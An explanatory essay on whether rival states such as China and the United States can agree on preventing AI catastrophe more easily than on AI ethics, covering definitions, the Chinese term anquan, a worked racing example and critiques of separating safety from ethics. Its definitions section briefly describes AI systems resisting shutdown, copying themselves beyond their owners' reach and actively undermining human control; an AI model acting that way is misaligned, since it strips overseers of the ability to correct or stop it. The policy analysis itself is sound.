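# Avoiding AI catastrophe as common ground between states that disagree on AI ethics

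## The argument and the words it uses

The common-ground argument is that states with different values can agree on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophes more easily than on AI ethics. Such catastrophes include an epidemic that terrorists start with an AI system's help, or a powerful AI system that nobody can switch off. In this debate, AI ethics means questions about how AI should treat people and what it may say, such as those of fairness, privacy, speech and dignity. The scientists and diplomats who make the argument usually have China and the United States in mind.

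China and the United States differ sharply over what an AI may say about politics. Before launching a chatbot in China, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Alex Colville explains in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the regulator's standards list 31 risks for developers to guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. When asked about democratization in Taiwan, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu answered that no such process existed. A comparable rule in the United States would conflict with the constitution's protection of speech.

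Yet on 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for AI incidents. Beijing confirmed this the next day. The governments did this without settling on a name for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) prints the two official wordings together. The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council wrote "AI". The dialogue and the channel are modest steps, but they still need an explanation, and the common-ground argument provides one.

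### The argument in steps

A plain recent version of the argument appears in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes. The writer lists four dangers that recur in national policies: cyberattacks that escalate, AI help with biological or chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control. The writer concedes that the powers will keep competing for chips and capital, but argues that they can still cooperate to prevent the few outcomes "that would be catastrophic for all of them simultaneously". This reasoning has four premises.

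1. Some outcomes of AI would be disastrous for every state, whatever its values.
2. States can describe those outcomes, and take measures against them, without first settling their disputes over AI ethics.
3. States disagree less about preventing those outcomes than about AI ethics.
4. Rival states can act together where their interests coincide, even while they compete elsewhere.

Therefore, states with different values can agree on preventing AI catastrophes more easily than on AI ethics.

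"Agree" here means to reach a practical agreement, which is an agreement on what to do between parties with different reasons for doing it. For example, Chinese officials might support testing chatbots for dangerous biological knowledge to protect social stability, and American officials might support it to counter terrorism. The same test would serve both purposes, and neither side would have to adopt the other's reasons.

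Most of the dispute concerns premises 2 and 3. Premise 2, the separability claim, is that states can separate the prevention of catastrophe from contested ethics. Premise 3, the comparative claim, is that prevention is less contested than ethics. Either claim can be false while the other is true, though people easily confuse them.

Suppose every government wants to stop terrorists from using AI to design a pathogen. To act on that shared aim, someone has to decide which biology questions a model should refuse, which researchers may ask them anyway, and whether the company may read its users' conversations to catch dangerous requests that get through. These are questions about speech and privacy. In this case, the comparative claim would be true of the aim, but the separability claim would be false of the means.

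A rule can also be separable from ethical disputes and still fail to win consensus. For example, states could require developers to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Writing that rule requires no view on fairness or free speech, but states might still quarrel bitterly over it because one of them thinks the danger is speculative, or suspects that its rival wants to use the rule to slow it down.

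Mass persuasion fits poorly on GCSP's list for this reason. A government that wants to prevent "manipulation" by AI has to say which persuasion is legitimate, and Beijing and Washington disagree deeply about that. The pathogen example supports the argument much better, which may be why the argument's defenders use it so often.

### What the terms mean

A recruitment program that marks down women's applications is a standard example of a problem in AI ethics. Whether it is also a problem in AI safety depends on what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes two meanings. On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, so repairing the recruitment program counts. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harm from future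 systems, so the repair falls outside it or at its edge. Research into whether an AI system would resist being shut down counts on both.

The two philosophers prefer the broad meaning. The common-ground argument needs the narrow one, since on the broad meaning it would contrast AI ethics with a field that already contains much of AI ethics. (Much, though not all: Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave some questions about power and legitimacy outside even the broad field, because those questions are not about reducing harm.)

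Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital services. A cyberattack that cut off a large country's electricity for weeks would be an example. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as when AI systems take power from people for good. Existential disasters make up a minority of catastrophes, so a government can worry about the power cut while regarding the takeover as fiction. Two governments that say they worry about "catastrophic risk" may be thinking of different events.

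Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when an extremist gets a chatbot's help in making a nerve agent. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it, for instance because a system has copied itself onto computers that its owner cannot find. This can happen without anyone intending harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, lists loss of control under malfunctions and malicious use as a separate category.

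Definitions of loss of control vary. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 wording, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", so it includes cases where the path is clear but ruinous. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), used a definition in which the systems must pose "catastrophic and existential risks". The European Union's code of practice has a much broader definition, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which requires only that people may lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An automated trading program that cannot be shut down for an afternoon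 might meet the European definition, but it would not meet the Shanghai one unless it also threatened a catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which compares such definitions, found no clear common one in the literature.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people hand over one decision after another until nobody can take them back, even though no system has resisted. The passive kind is harder to cover in an agreement between states because there may be no moment at which anyone could report an incident.

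Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as a leading laboratory's newest flagship model. Because these systems keep changing, many lawmakers identify them by the amount of computation used in training. According to GCSP, South Korea's rules and a Chinese framework both use a reference point near 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The two therefore roughly agree on which systems deserve scrutiny, but that doesn't settle what examiners should look for.

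In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues have tried to draw the line that the separability claim requires. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition drops these topics and covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier, leaving the broader concerns to other bodies such as a United Nations scientific panel. A large international team can evidently write about AI dangers while setting aside much of AI ethics. It is less clear how far this supports the common-ground argument. The team narrowed the scope to deepen its analysis and avoid duplicating others' work, and did not claim that states found the omitted topics harder to agree on. The 2026 edition also keeps chapters on influence and manipulation and on human autonomy, both of which raise many ethical questions. States' nominees gave technical feedback but did not endorse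 any policy, and the published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Comparing Chinese and English texts is also difficult because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that threats in the surroundings do to the system. If a self-driving car has no fault but its cameras perform too poorly to detect a pedestrian, that is a safety problem. If an attacker tampers with the car's software, that is a security problem, which may well lead to a safety problem. The distinction matters enough in English that the British government signalled a change of mission in February 2025 by renaming its AI Safety Institute the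 AI Security Institute, but in ordinary Chinese technical usage both names contain *anquan*.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that Russian, too, has a single word, *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security. When American officials considered sharing nuclear know-how with other countries, they often found it more feasible to share methods for preventing accidents than methods for stopping intruders, because the latter could reveal weaknesses in their own defences. They therefore had to specify which they meant, in languages that used one word for both. Qi and colleagues expect similar trouble with AI, where one side could agree to cooperate on "AI safety" and then find that the other had security in mind as well.

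Translators render the Chinese word *anquan* in different ways. *Translation* (2019), by Stanford University's DigiChina project, gives the title of a Chinese white paper as "AI Security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, used both "safety" and "security" in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. Chinese technology companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024 and used "AI safety and security" in their English version. English readers who search for "safety" will therefore get different results depending on the translator.

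*Anquan* can also mean the political security of the state. *Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says China's standards for generative AI reflect leaders' concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. One standard that CSET translated lists more than 30 "safety" risks. Some, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, are familiar everywhere, and an English speaker would call them ethical issues. Others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system. Zhao proposes reserving *anquan* for safety and using another word, *anbao* (安保), for security. That would help engineers, but a foreign reader still could not tell whether a given "safety" rule protects the public or the Party.

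Colville notes that some Western researchers see Chinese and international thinking on AI safety converging. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to include existential dangers under the term *anquan*. Colville is sceptical because, he argues, the state's first priority remains political control. Both observations can be true because *anquan* can cover both concerns, so a mention of the word proves very little either way. A useful comparison has to be based on the specific harm a text describes, such as AI escaping human control or chatbots "undermining national unity", rather than the term it uses.

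### How safety and ethics became separate communities

In English, the labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" come from different research traditions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether an AI much smarter than people could lead to human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, turned such worries into a list of engineering tasks. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and ranks extinction risks high, shaped the field's priorities. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics, and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers studied systems already in use and asked whom those systems harmed. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to suspect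 that it was pursuing a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers tend to suspect that it was reproducing an old injustice.

Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. People on the engineering side reply that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system.

To measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research, Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled them by their safety and ethics keywords, and mapped who wrote with whom. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the camps. The division is clearly real, though keywords are a crude way to measure it. By the same method, 51 per cent of the researchers with two or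 more papers counted as "mixed", so many people work in both vocabularies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues that one can accept the general concept of AI safety and reject a particular conception of it, such as one that gives superhuman AI a special place in human history.

This history matters to the common-ground argument because diplomats inherited the distinction between safety and ethics from academic researchers, who had different training and did not much like each other's priorities. Diplomats did not base it on what states could agree on, and the drafters of China's standards, who put bias and state security on one list, have not followed it. The distinction may still turn out to be the right one for diplomacy, but its familiarity in English is not evidence that it is.

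People have taken three positions on this argument. Defenders of common ground hold that states can set aside their ethical disputes and cooperate against disasters they all fear. Defenders of inseparability hold that deciding what counts as a catastrophe, or what to give up to prevent one, requires taking sides on contested values. Those who put politics first hold that the real obstacle is rivalry and distrust between states, whatever their values.

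## The case that rivals can agree on catastrophe without agreeing on ethics

When a company's recruitment program marks down women's applications, most of the harm falls on people in the country where the company uses it. Foreign governments may disapprove, but they lose little by leaving the matter alone. But if a terrorist used a chatbot to design a contagious virus, the virus would soon reach other countries. Defenders of common ground therefore argue that even a government that cares only about its own citizens has a reason to want foreign AI developers to guard against such misuse.

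### Why self-interest favours prevention

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes this argument in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published in May 2026, ahead of President Trump's visit to China. Xiao worries that AI could give small groups, or even individuals, biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and writes that "Neither China nor the United States benefits from such a future."

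Xiao also describes the danger of misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent malfunctions and breaks into a Chinese power station's network. Chinese officials might not know whether it was a fault or an attack, and might retaliate. Both governments would then want a quick way to explain what had happened, whatever they thought about privacy or free speech.

Brundage and Werner (2025) make a similar case from the American side in *America First Meets Safety First*. They argue that as AI systems become easier to copy, a rogue actor becomes more likely to use one to create a pathogen, and that the United States and China could reduce this danger better together than apart. They see an opening in President Trump's diplomacy, which in his first term was "driven more by shared interests than shared values". They think the Biden administration tended to bundle AI policy with a broad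 range of social issues. They suggest that cooperation on single policies may become easier if Washington stops prioritizing a liberal international order, which has long been a source of friction with China.

Brundage and Werner claim only that the two countries' interests partly overlap. Both countries want humanity to survive, but their interests diverge over who gains more from AI and who ends up with more power. A state may therefore want everyone to be careful and still be tempted to cut corners to get ahead.

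### When a shared wish to survive is enough

In a simple example with illustrative numbers, two states each choose whether to race to build more powerful AI or hold back. The example shows how strong the temptation to race must be to outweigh the wish to survive.

- A state that races alone gains a lead worth 10 points.
- A state that holds back while its rival races loses 30 points.
- A catastrophe costs each state 100 points.
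- Each state that races adds a probability *p* of catastrophe, so the total risk is *p* if one races and 2*p* if both do.
- If both race, neither gains a lead.

A state that races alone can therefore expect 10 − 100*p* points, and the state it leaves behind can expect −30 − 100*p*. If both race, each can expect −200*p*. If both hold back, each gets 0. The table gives one state's expected points for three values of *p*.

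| Risk added by each racer | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +5 | −35 | −10 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −50 | −40 |
| 40% | 0 | −30 | −70 | −80 |

If a state expects its rival to hold back, it does better by racing only when 10 − 100*p* is more than 0, so when *p* is below 10 per cent. If it expects its rival to race, it does better by racing only when −200*p* is more than −30 − 100*p*, so when *p* is below 30 per cent.

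Below 10 per cent, then, racing is better for each state whatever the other does. At 5 per cent both race and each expects to lose 10 points, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments may want to survive, and may even know that they would be better off if both held back, but they will still race.

Between 10 and 30 per cent, each state holds back only if it expects the other to do so. At 20 per cent, two states that trust each other will both hold back, but if each expects the other to race, both will race and lose 40 points each. Talks and inspections can do the most good in this range, because each government only needs assurance about the other. Above 30 per cent, holding back is better whatever the other state does, so neither needs assurance.

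The lower limit is the value of a lead divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and the upper limit is the loss from being left behind divided by the loss from a catastrophe. Whether a government races therefore depends as much on its estimates of risk and advantage as on its wish to survive. Suppose one government puts *p* at 5 per cent and the other at 20. The less worried government races in any case. If the more worried one foresees this, it races too, so its greater fear of catastrophe does not make anyone safer.

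Estimates of advantage can do similar damage. Brundage and Werner warn that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they might respond with extreme measures, from cutting corners on safety to declaring war. In the example, this fear would raise the loss from being left behind. If that loss rose from 30 points to 45, a state that expected its rival to race would race too unless *p* exceeded 45 per cent. Brundage and Werner therefore want Washington to reassure Beijing that it doesn't mean to destabilize the Party's authority. Disagreement about values matters here because how much a government fears its rival's lead depends partly on what it thinks the rival would do with that lead.

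The upper limit also depends on the assumption that the two racers' risks add up. If the risks are independent, a second racer adds only *p*(1 − *p*), because in some cases the first racer would have caused a catastrophe anyway. That never exceeds 25 per cent, so a state loses at most 25 points by joining the race but loses 30 by staying behind. A state that expected its rival to race would then always race too, however dangerous racing was.

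The example gives the common-ground argument more support when the danger comes from non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act without a government's authority. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes with little effort, and a state whose chatbots hand out such recipes gains almost no lead. If a state gains 1 point from a lead and loses 2 from being left behind, it does better to take the precaution whenever skipping it would add more than 2 per cent to the risk of catastrophe. Shared interest is therefore a much stronger reason for states to cooperate against terrorists than to agree to slow down in building powerful AI.

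An agreement can help even where racing is tempting. At 5 per cent, a lone racer ends up 5 points ahead, so a sure penalty of more than 5 points would make holding back the better choice for any state that expected its rival to hold back. Cheating would have to bring the penalty reliably, and inspectors would have to be able to detect it. Brundage and Werner suggest that each country could check the other's compliance by tracking the use of computing power. The governments would also have to agree on terms while disagreeing about much else.

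### How people agree without sharing reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied the same difficulty within a single country. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he asks how judges who disagree about the meaning of liberty or equality can decide cases together. He argues that they reach "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it but leave the deeper principle unsettled.

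One of his examples is a law that protects endangered species. Some people support it because they think humans have duties to nature, others because the loss of a species can upset an ecosystem, and others because an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine. Likewise, two people may agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour is sensible, and that a particular driver broke it, without a theory of why the state may punish people.

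Sunstein's most detailed case is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others urged it to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence detailed enough to identify them. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had passed before, with some departures for stated reasons.

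People can also agree on a principle and disagree about cases. Almost everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. Sunstein is more interested in agreement about particulars, which he contrasts with the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different outlooks share abstract principles of justice. Sunstein writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that when participants in a legal dispute cannot agree on an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. Diplomats who cannot agree on what human dignity requires of AI could similarly try to agree that no public chatbot should explain how to make a nerve agent.

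Sunstein argues that judges who avoid grand theories spare the losing side a humiliation, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". The same advantage matters a good deal between rival states, because a government could accept a rule on testing chatbots without conceding anything about free speech or social stability.

Still, Sunstein designed the theory for courts. Judges have to decide the cases before them and the losing side has to obey, but a government can leave negotiations, or sign an agreement and then ignore it. The Sentencing Commission could also draw on a long record of past sentences, while no comparable record exists of how states have handled frontier AI. Sunstein explains how people who already need an agreement can reach one, so the argument has to show separately that rival states need one too.

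### From courtrooms to states

In 2020, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu, scholars based in Cambridge and Beijing, applied Sunstein's idea to cooperation on AI policy between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. In their view, countries do not need common rules for every use of AI, and where they do, they can often agree on practice while disagreeing on principle. Two countries that weigh patient privacy against better treatment differently can each keep their own rules for AI in hospitals, but neither can protect itself alone from a military crisis in which automated systems on both sides react faster than people can think.

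They borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Western philosophies tend to give the individual a special place in the universe, and Buddhism gives the individual much less importance, yet people in both traditions have found grounds for the same human rights. They also mention the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states with very different moral outlooks have supported. The treaty is weaker support for their argument because no nuclear-armed state had joined it, and the governments that accepted the ban had the least to give up.

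The five scholars also believe that people overestimate how deep the disagreements go. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan for China to become "a primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Some English translations changed this to "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that China would "dominate the industries of AI" by that date. Mistrust between governments surely has other causes, but scholars can at least correct mistranslations like this one.

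They are also optimistic about ethics. They point out that AI principles published in Beijing in 2019 endorse privacy, dignity and fairness, and that the Chinese authorities had banned more than 100 apps for violating users' privacy. If they are right, states can reach practical agreements on ethical questions too, which weakens the claim that catastrophe is easier to agree on than ethics. They support that claim only tentatively, writing that because people in every culture value safety and security, agreements to avoid threats to these "may be an easier starting point". They add that scholars should not neglect shared hopes for AI.

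*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) develops Sunstein's idea for AI policy in more detail, but applies it to a different disagreement, between researchers who study AI's present harms and researchers who worry about much more powerful future systems. The paper calls for the two groups to cooperate. It argues that an incompletely theorized agreement is suitable when people are unlikely to settle their disagreement soon and urgently need to act on a shared practical problem. For example, both groups could support norms that make researchers consider how others might misuse their work before they publish it. One group might want to prevent the abuse of vulnerable people, and the other might fear the open release of dangerous systems later on.

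Stix and Maas's argument about researchers doesn't transfer easily to rival states. The researchers they have in mind all want AI policy to be responsible and compete at most for attention and influence, whereas either of two rival states may hope to gain from the other's restraint. Their list of promising topics doesn't transfer well either. They suggest cooperation against disinformation and against "perception control", by which authorities shape what citizens think. Beijing and Washington would struggle to cooperate on either topic, so states would need their own list.

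### Measures that rivals could each defend

The opinion piece that GCSP republished offers such a list under the heading "Instruments, not ideology". Its main items are a computing threshold for deciding which systems to examine, testing before release, and incident reporting. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before releasing them. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the organization Concordia, has written a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release. New York's law gives companies about 72 hours to report an incident, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting. The writer proposes a common definition of a critical incident that would include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a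 harmful autonomous cyberattack, and a significant loss of control.

The writer argues that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow practical measures of this sort and grew from there. Similar domestic rules do make an international one easier to adopt, because companies in both countries would already be doing most of what it required. But they are weaker evidence that rivals agree, since a country can test its own models entirely for its own benefit, and a voluntary domestic scheme involves no commitment to other countries. The same article contains better evidence. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Based on the worked example, this is also the sort of danger on which we would expect rivals to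 agree.

Xiao's proposals overlap with this list. Xiao wants the two governments to strengthen communication about major AI incidents, support joint discussions on testing, and adopt confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber stability. Xiao also values Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts who do not represent their governments, like the Pugwash meetings of scientists during the Cold War. According to Xiao, these talks have continued through the recent tensions and have covered loss of control, AI-enabled cyber threats, biological risks and terminology. Chinese and Western scientists have also made joint proposals through IDAIS.

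A Chinese scholar and a Western commentator have arrived at much the same short list, as we would expect if the common-ground argument is right. But Xiao also calls for "a shift in mindset" in Washington and criticizes its habit of viewing AI in terms of technological containment. An American official might agree with every item on the list and still suspect that the real aim was to loosen export controls on chips.

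### Is such an agreement too thin?

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong raised a deeper objection in an earlier debate about computers and culture. Several scholars hoped that people everywhere could share norms on matters such as privacy while justifying or interpreting them in their own ways. In *What Should We Share?*, Wong (2009) replies that such norms end up either "open" or "thin". A norm is open if each culture may interpret it as it likes, so almost any conduct can count as compliance. It is thin if it has no substantial moral content.

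Wong argues that different justifications do not solve the problem. If the justifications are moral, each culture has too many of them, and the same culture can contain a moral case for a norm and another against it. Chinese culture includes Confucian, Daoist and Zen traditions, and Western philosophers disagree among themselves just as much. If the justifications are practical, the norm loses its moral force. For example, if the only argument against China's internet surveillance is that it damages the Chinese government's own interests, then a government that continues it is incompetent, but nobody can say on that basis that it is doing wrong.

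Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a norm is stronger when people can defend it from several moral starting points. They agree with Wong that it would be worrying if cultures reached agreement for reasons with little moral content. Their answer works for human rights, if Taylor is right about them, but it is less convincing for an agreement between governments each acting in its own interest.

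Wong asks whether people may morally condemn someone who breaks a norm, but an agreement to prevent AI catastrophe can work without moral condemnation. If a government promises to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours and then conceals one for a month, it has broken the agreement, and its partners can stop sharing their own reports whether or not they think it acted immorally. Like a speed limit, such a rule can specify exactly what to do without including much moral reasoning, whereas the principle "AI must respect human dignity" has far more moral content but gives an engineer far less guidance.

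Precise terms are hard to agree on. Stix and Maas warn that a badly drafted agreement may settle on a phrase such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" when people need a certification scheme with named tests. They regard this as the worst of both worlds, since the parties stop arguing about their differences but get no usable policy. They propose tying every agreement to concrete measures.

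Even a precise agreement may not last. Stix and Maas call such agreements stopgaps and expect them to be brittle if AI changes quickly, because the parties have never worked out where their practical agreement would end. In the worked example, for instance, two states that trust each other both hold back at a risk of 20 per cent. If a technical advance then raised the value of a lead from 10 points to 25, each would do better by racing, although neither had changed its mind about the danger.

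Parties that support a rule for different reasons can also disagree about whether it should apply to a new case. Suppose that China and the United States agree to test public chatbots for dangerous biological knowledge, China to protect social stability and the United States to prevent terrorism. A company then builds a more capable biology model and sells it only to licensed laboratories. American officials might want to test it, because a terrorist could get a job in a laboratory. Chinese officials might see no need, because the public would never use it. In a national legal system, a court could decide whether to extend the rule by analogy. The two governments would have to negotiate again, unless they had agreed beforehand on who should decide.

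## The case that safety cannot be separated from contested ethics

People who think safety cannot be separated from contested ethics argue that governments face ethical disputes long before they have to decide a hard case such as the licensed biology model. In their view, ethical choices already shape how governments define the goal of "safe AI", which measures they choose to reach it, and which dangers they address first.

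Much of this case goes back to 2023, when the British government was investing £100 million in an AI task force and planning a summit on AI safety. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They wrote that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

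A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it. For example, a technical test of a program that picks out welfare claims for investigation might measure how often it makes mistakes. A sociotechnical study would also examine whether claimants can appeal and whether officials gain anything by ignoring the mistakes. Critics have used this approach to make several arguments against treating the prevention of AI catastrophe as neutral, some of which are much more serious problems for the common-ground argument than others.

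### Which humans are in control

Suppose a government uses AI to read every citizen's messages, identify dissidents and send the police to their homes. The system obeys every order and shuts down whenever the interior minister asks. It is safe if safety means that humans keep control of AI, but the dissidents would not consider it safe.

Lazar and Nelson ask in their title on whose terms AI should be safe. In *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Victor Zhenyi Wang asks "safety for whom?" and argues that people who worry about existential risk speak of humanity as a whole, and so never have to specify whose safety they mean. Wang cites a speech that Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave around the time of the British summit. Harris asked whether it is not existential for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake pictures.

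The objection is most serious where technical success would make oppression easier. An oppressive government normally depends on soldiers and clerks, who may refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly. Research that improved human control by making AI systems perfectly obedient could remove that check, which would help whoever already held power.

One reply is to widen the meaning of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count surveillance and the private concentration of power among the harms that AI safety research should reduce, so on their account the police system is unsafe. This answers the complaint about the word, but it doesn't help diplomats, because Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which surveillance is harmful before they could agree on what is safe.

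A better reply for diplomats is that control is only one of the things we want from an AI system. A controllable system can still be used for harm, but bystanders have good reason to want every system to be controllable. The dissidents, for example, would be no better off if the ministry lost control of the police system and nobody could switch it off. Two governments can work to prevent that while each condemns what the other's systems do.

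*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) suggests why very different governments might share an interest in avoiding AI catastrophe. AI that strengthens non-state actors, or that becomes hard to control, threatens a state's monopoly on the use of force, which states of every kind want to keep. The explanation is plausible, but it supports much of the critics' point, because the interest it describes belongs to governments, and the opponents of an oppressive government fear its monopoly on force. The argument about control therefore gives little reason to doubt that states will agree, but it does raise the question of whom their agreement would protect.

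### Who pays for prevention, and who gains power from it

Some developers release open models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose governments banned the most capable ones because terrorists could remove the safeguards. The ban might save lives everywhere. But a university in a poor country that had run such a model on its own computers would have to pay a foreign company for access to a closed one.

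Licences also burden small companies more than large ones. If a licence to train a powerful model costs $10 million, a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.05 per cent of it on the licence, and a start-up with $20 million spends half. Somebody has to decide who gets a licence, and monitoring gives somebody the right to inspect other people's work. How to share out these costs and powers is a question of justice, even if everyone agrees about the danger.

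Marie-Therese Png of the University of Oxford made such an argument at a Stanford University workshop in November 2023. According to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), Png argued that a handful of companies and states hold most of the power over AI. Developers use cheap labour from the Global South, but people there are often excluded from assessing the systems. Png also held that power shapes what people recognize as a risk.

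At the same workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defended wider participation with a mathematical result from AI safety research. He and Simon Zhuang had shown what happens when a person cares about several independent things but tells an AI system to maximize only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the system eventually makes that person arbitrarily badly off, because it takes resources from whatever the instructions leave out. For example, a system told to maximize a factory's output, without mentioning workers' rest, would keep cutting rest as long as this raised output.

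Hadfield-Menell then replaced one person's several goals with the goals of several people. The same proof implies that anyone the designers ignore will end up worse off, rather than merely missing out on the benefits.

The result concerns optimizing systems, but treaties offer an analogy. Suppose China and the United States can choose between two measures that reduce the risk of catastrophe equally. Under the first, each of them loses 5 points and other countries lose nothing. Under the second, each of them loses 1 point and other countries lose 50. If only the two powers are negotiating, and they consider only their own losses, they will choose the second.

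Some audience members at Stanford questioned whether the goals are independent. This matters because a measure that stops an engineered epidemic protects people in Nairobi as well as in Beijing. Third countries could therefore bear an unfair share of the burden and still benefit overall. They would have a legitimate complaint about the terms but might rationally prefer the agreement to none.

Some measures are also more unfair than others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a state that fears biological terrorism at home and so requires closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Its own companies bear most of the cost, and foreigners are safer too. By contrast, a state that imposes limits on chips may gain from its rival's loss. Wang notes that American export controls on chips are mostly about competition with China, but can also count as a safety measure because they restrict who can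 build frontier systems.

Governments must also decide how much prevention to pay for. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe how Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, approached the question "How safe is safe enough?" Starr distinguished two ways of valuing harm. If we simply add up days of disability, one person disabled for a year is as bad as 365 people disabled for a day each. If we think each further day harms the same person more, the single long disability is worse. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought matched the risks people accept in daily life. Choosing that limit is a value judgement, even though engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets it.

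Starr also thought autocracies and military organizations lean towards counting the total harm to society, while democracies mix the two approaches. If so, autocracies and democracies might set different limits for AI. But this was one engineer's generalization, and we would need to compare the limits governments actually set before relying on it.

States can often reach a practical agreement on such questions, for instance by splitting a cost evenly, without agreeing on what is fair. This is a good reply for the countries in the negotiations, but it doesn't help those that weren't invited.

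### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debate handles such risks, quotes this line to dispute it. The editors worried that attention is limited. Lazar and Nelson gave a more specific version of this worry, noting that large AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.

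Some people make preventing extinction their top priority because they accept longtermism. AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a critical account, defines longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. On this view, slightly reducing the chance of extinction could matter more than building a hospital. This ethical position is contested, but a government can fear an epidemic that could kill its own citizens next year without holding it.

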